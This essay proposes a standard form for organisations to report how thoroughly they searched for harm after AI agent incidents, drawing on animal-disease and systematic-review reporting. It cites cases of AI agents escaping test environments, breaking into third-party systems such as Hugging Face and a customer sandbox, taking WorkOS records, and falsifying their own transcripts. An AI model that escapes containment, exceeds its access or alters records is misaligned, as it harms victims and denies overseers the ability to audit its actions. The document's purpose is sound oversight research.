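1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.95

If 0.1% of cattle are infected, a random sample of 300 has a 26% chance of including at least one infected animal. Finding no infection in 300 cattle is therefore poor evidence against a rare infection, though it is good evidence against a widespread one. A company that reports finding no data theft should likewise state the smallest theft its search could reliably have found.

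WOAH also accepts a long quiet period as evidence. A country can count as free of a disease without a dedicated survey if it has had no cases for 25 years and infected animals are likely to show recognisable signs. For at least the past 10 years, it must also have required people to report the disease and had an early warning system. Someone who cites months of silence after an AI incident should similarly explain what sign the harm would have produced and who would have reported it.

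Medical researchers have the most detailed rules for describing a search. A systematic review gathers all the studies on a question, so its conclusions depend on how well the reviewers searched. *The PRISMA 2020 statement* (Page, McKenzie and colleagues, 2021) lists 27 items that a review should report. Reviewers should name every source they searched, with the date of the last search, and give their full search terms, including any filters. They should also report how many people screened each record, whether those people worked independently, what automated tools they used, and how many records remained at each stage.

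If Okta had published the filter that misled its investigators in 2023, an outside reader could have asked about it.

### The ten fields

Existing proposals for AI incidents mostly aim to explain why an agent misbehaved. Ezell and colleagues want incident reports to identify the exact model version and the tools the agent could use, and to include activity logs with sensitive details removed. In July 2026, METR called for independent researchers to lead investigations of serious incidents, or at least review them in depth. According to The Decoder, METR wanted these researchers to have complete transcripts, interviews with staff and the ability to run the models involved. Investigators could also use much of this material to look for harm. The form adds a question missing from both proposals, which is how likely investigators would have been to find harm if there was any.

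| Field | What the organisation writes | Where the idea comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Harm hypothesis | The harm, and the smallest case the search could reliably find | Animal disease surveys |
| Systems and dates covered | Where investigators looked, and for what period | Plant health |
| Records used | Types of record, how far back they go, and known gaps | Systematic reviews; proposals for AI incidents |
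| Method and reviewers | Search terms, filters, who or what read the records, and how many records remained at each stage | Systematic reviews |
| Measured recall | The result of a seeded test, or "not measured" | Animal disease surveys, which report how often a test detects an infection |
| Could the agent have changed the records? | Which records, and from what date | The METR and Redwood investigation |
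| Independence of the searches | What the searches had in common, who supplied the records, and any payments | Systematic reviews |
| Estimated d | A best estimate and a range | Animal disease surveys |
| What was not searched | Systems, dates and harms left out | The METR and Redwood investigation |
| Next update | A date | Plant health, where agencies re-evaluate a pest's status |

The question about changed records has no equivalent in the older rules, since a beetle can't edit a survey.

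An organisation could make itself look good by choosing a narrow harm hypothesis. If it searched thoroughly for altered files but barely looked for copied ones, it could fill in the form for alteration only. It should therefore complete a line for each of the five harms (reading, copying, alteration, kept access and later use of stolen credentials) on each system the agent reached, and write "not examined" where that is true. Page and colleagues' checklist also asks reviewers to report any changes to their original plan. Under a similar rule, an organisation that listed its hypotheses in the first week and later dropped one would have to explain why.

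This only partly solves the problem, because the organisation still decides which systems to list. In September 2022, LastPass could have filled in every line for its development environment and left out the cloud storage from which an intruder was copying customers' vaults.

A different objection to the fields about records is that the details help attackers. An intruder who knows that a company deletes its logs after 90 days knows how long to wait before using stolen credentials. The public form can leave out the names of machines and products, since readers mainly need to know which systems had logs for the relevant dates. Ezell and colleagues suggest a similar split, with redacted logs in the report and fuller ones for investigators who request them. A company can also wait to describe a gap until it has closed it, as long as its estimate of d already allows for the gap. But some gaps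 take years to close, and until then the public has to trust an estimate it can't check.

No form can make up for records that a developer has deleted. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep complete logs for an initial period and extend it if an investigation needs more time. They suggest longer periods where harm is more likely or more serious, such as when an agent can make purchases from a user's accounts. When they wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its policies. A developer that kept transcripts for only 30 days could not have used them in August to find out what its agent had done to a Medicare portal in June. Some approved business customers also have agreements under which the developer stores nothing, so if one of their agents caused harm, only their own records could show it.

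Investigators may also object that a figure for d would be falsely precise. They can rarely justify a figure as exact as 0.74, but they can give a range, and even a wide range helps readers more than no figure. WOAH asks countries to document their assumptions and uncertainties and how these affect the conclusion. A company could do the same in a few sentences.

A harder problem is that nobody knows whether companies' estimates would be accurate. The follow-up study of absence statements suggested earlier could test them. Until someone does that study, a high estimate without a measured recall deserves some suspicion.

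The form should include the date of the next update because a good search takes time. METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggested that narrower ones could establish basic facts sooner. An organisation could publish the form within days of an incident, marking most lines "not examined", and fill them in as it searches. Readers would notice if the promised date passed without an update.

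### Four grades of absence

Most people will read only one sentence of an incident report, so the form also needs standard sentences for stating the conclusion. Each should name the system, the period covered and the date of the statement.

| Grade | When to use it | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Could not have occurred | The system's design ruled out the harm, and somebody tested the barrier as it stood during the incident | "[Harm] could not have occurred, because [barrier]. [Name] tested this on [date]." |
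| Not found, strong search | The best estimate of d is at least 0.9, with evidence for both coverage and recall | "We did not find [harm]. Our search would very probably have found it (d about [value], range [values])." |
| Not found, limited search | The best estimate of d is at least 0.5, but the search does not qualify as strong | "We did not find [harm], but our search could have missed it (d about [value], range [values])." |
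| Cannot be determined | The best estimate of d is below 0.5, or there is no basis for one | "We cannot determine whether [harm] occurred, because [reason]." |

The thresholds are a choice. A search is graded strong if finding nothing divides the odds of harm by at least 10, and limited if it divides them by at least 2. The grade depends on the best estimate because using the bottom of the range would give organisations a reason to make their ranges too narrow.

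A claim that something "could not have occurred" needs to be tested, because organisations can be wrong about their own systems. Anthropic and its partner, for example, mistakenly believed that their test machines had no live internet access. The IPPC has a comparable rule for plant health. A cold climate may explain why a pest has died out, but the IPPC still expects surveillance to show that the pest is gone.

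An organisation can't use any of the four grades once it has found a case of the harm. WOAH applies the same rule to disease, so a single infected animal normally ends a country's claim to be free of the disease, even if the infection is far rarer than its survey was designed to detect. A company that has found one stolen customer file should report the theft. It can then use the form for the narrower question of whether the agent took any others.

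Of the findings assessed earlier, OpenAI's on its substituted container image (illustrative d of 0.75) and Hugging Face's on public models (0.60) would count as limited searches. Hugging Face's check of its published software (0.95) could count as strong if the company showed that the agents could not have edited the list of expected hashes. The assurance about the Medicare portal could be classed as "could not have occurred" if a test showed that the statistics server had no route to patients' records.

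An organisation that doesn't want to investigate could just write that harm "cannot be determined". That would at least be honest, and readers would know to keep their original estimate of the probability of harm. A presumption of harm like the one in US health privacy law would discourage this answer, because the organisation would have to treat the incident as harmful unless it could show that harm was unlikely.

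### One METR finding in the new form

Wijk and colleagues published enough about their investigation of the OpenAI incident for a reader to complete the form for some of their findings. They used GPT-5.6 Sol to scan all their transcripts for twelve kinds of behaviour. One scan was for agents that had hacked other parties as a step toward hacking Hugging Face. They report that, as far as they could tell, it found no other major targets except OpenAI. Everything in the table except the estimate of d comes from their report.

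| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Harm hypothesis | Agents broke into a major target other than OpenAI, as a step toward hacking Hugging Face. Smallest detectable case: not stated |
| Systems and dates covered | Agents that took OpenAI's ExploitGym test and used the main message board, July 7 to July 13, 2026 |
| Records used | About 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning, containing a bit over 90% of the activity on the board. Some end early, and others lost activity when a workspace was reset |
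| Method and reviewers | GPT-5.6 Sol read every transcript in sections, listed relevant entries and rated them from 1 to 5. An AI analyst read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of others, then wrote a summary. The investigators read the analysis quickly |
| Measured recall | Not measured. A similar scan for falsified transcripts missed several known cases |
| Could the agents have changed the records? | Yes, in part. At least 96 transcripts contain falsified actions, all small and obvious |
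| Independence of the searches | One scan by one model, which also took part in the attack. OpenAI supplied the transcripts and free use of its models |
| Estimated d | About 0.55, range 0.3 to 0.8 (an outside estimate, explained below) |
| What was not searched | Break-ins unrelated to Hugging Face, activity after July 13, and the systems of possible victims |
| Next update | None promised for this finding. The investigators published it on August 26, 2026 and call their answers preliminary |

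The estimate of d is the product of three probabilities. There is about a 0.9 chance that the transcripts would contain the break-in. There might be a 0.7 chance that GPT-5.6 Sol flagged it, and a 0.85 chance that the flagged entry then survived the AI analyst's summary and a quick reading by the investigators. This makes d about 0.54. If the last two values were 0.5 and 0.7, d would be about 0.3, and if both were 0.95, about 0.8. A reader who started with a 0.30 probability of such a break-in would lower that to about 0.16 after the search found nothing, or to between 0.08 and 0.23 across that range of d.

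In the fixed wording, the finding would read, "We did not find that agents on the main message board broke into any other major target on the way to Hugging Face between July 7 and July 13, but our search could have missed it (d about 0.55, range 0.3 to 0.8)."

The result also depends on what counts as a major target. The same report describes agents running code in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, that a customer of the cloud company Modal had rented. It says that agents gained access through a hack of the customer and that Modal's own infrastructure was not compromised. Agents used the sandbox to reach the internet, which the customer might well consider harm. The sandbox would disprove a claim that the agents used no other organisation's systems on the way to Hugging Face. The investigators claimed only that there were "no other major targets", but a journalist could easily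 shorten that to "no other victims".

OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on seven questions, none of which was about the extent of the security compromise. The scan was a by-product of work on other questions, so it would be unfair to judge it as a dedicated search for victims. The investigators were unusually open about their limitations, but a reader has to combine facts from the main text, an appendix and several footnotes to learn how much this one finding is worth. The form would put those facts in one place.

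### A vague statement rewritten

The US Department of Education reported no impact to its services after agents tried to attack its school statistics website, but did not say what it had checked. If it had only confirmed that the website kept working, the new form would require something like this:

> We do not know whether anyone obtained non-public records from the Civil Rights Data Collection website on June 17, 2026, because we have not searched its request logs. We have confirmed that the website kept working. We still have the logs for that date and will report again by October 30.

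If the department had searched the logs, it could have written a much more reassuring statement. The details are invented:

> We did not find that anyone obtained non-public records from the Civil Rights Data Collection website between May 1 and September 30, 2026. Our search would very probably have detected this if it had happened (d about 0.95, range 0.8 to 0.99). Two analysts used software to check the size of the website's response to every request. They found 29 of 30 planted cases. Of 100 requests in the firewall's log, 99 also appeared in the website's log. We did not search the backup server, but we will report on it by November 15.

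Multiplying the two measurements, 0.99 × 29/30, gives an estimate for d of about 0.96. Both statements are compatible with "no impact to our services". If the prior probability that somebody obtained non-public records is 0.05, it stays at 0.05 after the first statement and falls to about 0.003 after the second.

### How much WorkOS disclosed

A bulletin from November 2026 comes closer to the form than most company statements. WorkOS, which sells login and user-management software, had found an intruder taking records from an internal tool used by its sales and support staff. WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* says the intruder was an AI agent that had escaped from a security researcher's test environment. The researcher came forward after reading the company's first post.

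The bulletin dates the first confirmed access to October 25 and the bulk download to October 30. It lists the types of data exposed, including customers' contact details and excerpts from support conversations. WorkOS also admits that the tool was open to the internet, accepted a predictable credential and had no rate limit on requests, and that the company's monitoring failed to detect the agent for five days. An employee noticed the unusual traffic only after the bulk download had ended. Readers can infer that a visitor who took a few records at a time might have gone unnoticed.

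WorkOS also had an unusually good way to check its logs. The researcher supplied request details and timestamps, and WorkOS and an outside forensics firm compared them with the company's records. The comparison confirmed whose agent it was. It could also have shown how complete the logs were, by measuring the share of the agent's requests that appeared in them. The bulletin's account of the comparison does not include that figure.

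Identifying one visitor doesn't rule out others, since anyone who found the tool's address and guessed the credential could have used it. The phrase "first confirmed" access leaves open the possibility of earlier visits. To report in this form, WorkOS would also need to say how long the tool had been open and whether its logs went back that far.

The other question is whether copies of the stolen data still exist. WorkOS reports that the researcher confirmed deleting all of it and sharing it with nobody, but the company is relying on the researcher's word and probably has no way to search for copies. The researcher seems cooperative and had little reason to keep the data, so the prior probability of misuse is low. But if the agent ran on a commercial model, the model's developer might have kept a copy of everything the agent read, under retention rules like Anthropic's, even if the researcher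 truthfully reported deleting everything. In the new form, WorkOS would write that it cannot determine whether other copies exist, and give the researcher's assurance as a reason to think they are unlikely.

### Getting organisations to use it

In medical journals, a good checklist hasn't guaranteed good reporting. *Systematic review search strategies are poorly reported and not reproducible* (Rethlefsen, Brigham and colleagues, 2024) examined 100 systematic reviews from November 2021, containing 453 database searches. Only 22 searches (4.9%) reported all six details the researchers considered essential, such as the date and the full search terms. The researchers could reproduce 47 searches to within 10% of the original number of results. Only one of the 100 reviews gave enough detail to be reproduced completely.

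Those reviewers had less to lose than a company does after an incident, because nobody sues a reviewer for leaving out a filter. If the form were voluntary, the organisations with the best searches would therefore probably complete it, and many others would submit it half-completed. A regulator could reject incomplete forms, and large customers could require complete ones in their contracts. Both could begin with the fields that are easiest to check, such as the dates covered and the number of records read.

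Fear of lawsuits is the most serious obstacle to reporting what was searched. A company that writes "we had no logs for this server" gives its opponents an admission they can use against it in court. Ezell and colleagues note that uncertainty about liability can discourage organisations from documenting incidents at all. Vague statements carry legal risks too, and the SEC fined Avaya for playing down an intrusion. But a lawyer may reasonably judge a detailed admission riskier than a vague but true statement.

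Lawmakers could reduce the risk by limiting how people can use the form in court. US law already bars people who sue for damages after a plane crash from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident report as evidence. But that protection covers an independent agency's report, and extending it to a company's account of its own failures would be harder to justify. The objection that victims might lose evidence they need remains largely unanswered.

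The form need not cost much to complete, because it asks organisations to describe whatever search they made, however small. A firm with two employees could fill it in within an hour, entering "not measured" under recall and "cannot be determined" as its grade. IPPC similarly allows an agency without highly reliable sources to use weaker ones, which increases the uncertainty but helps to show what information is missing. A firm that can do only a little searching can start with the system where harm is most likely or would matter most, much as vets test the animals at greatest risk. The agent's developer should complete most of the form anyway, because it has the transcripts.

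A small firm could still lose customers by being candid. If it writes "cannot be determined" while a competitor with equally poor logs writes "we found no evidence of harm", many customers will prefer the competitor. The firm would avoid this only if both had to use the same form.
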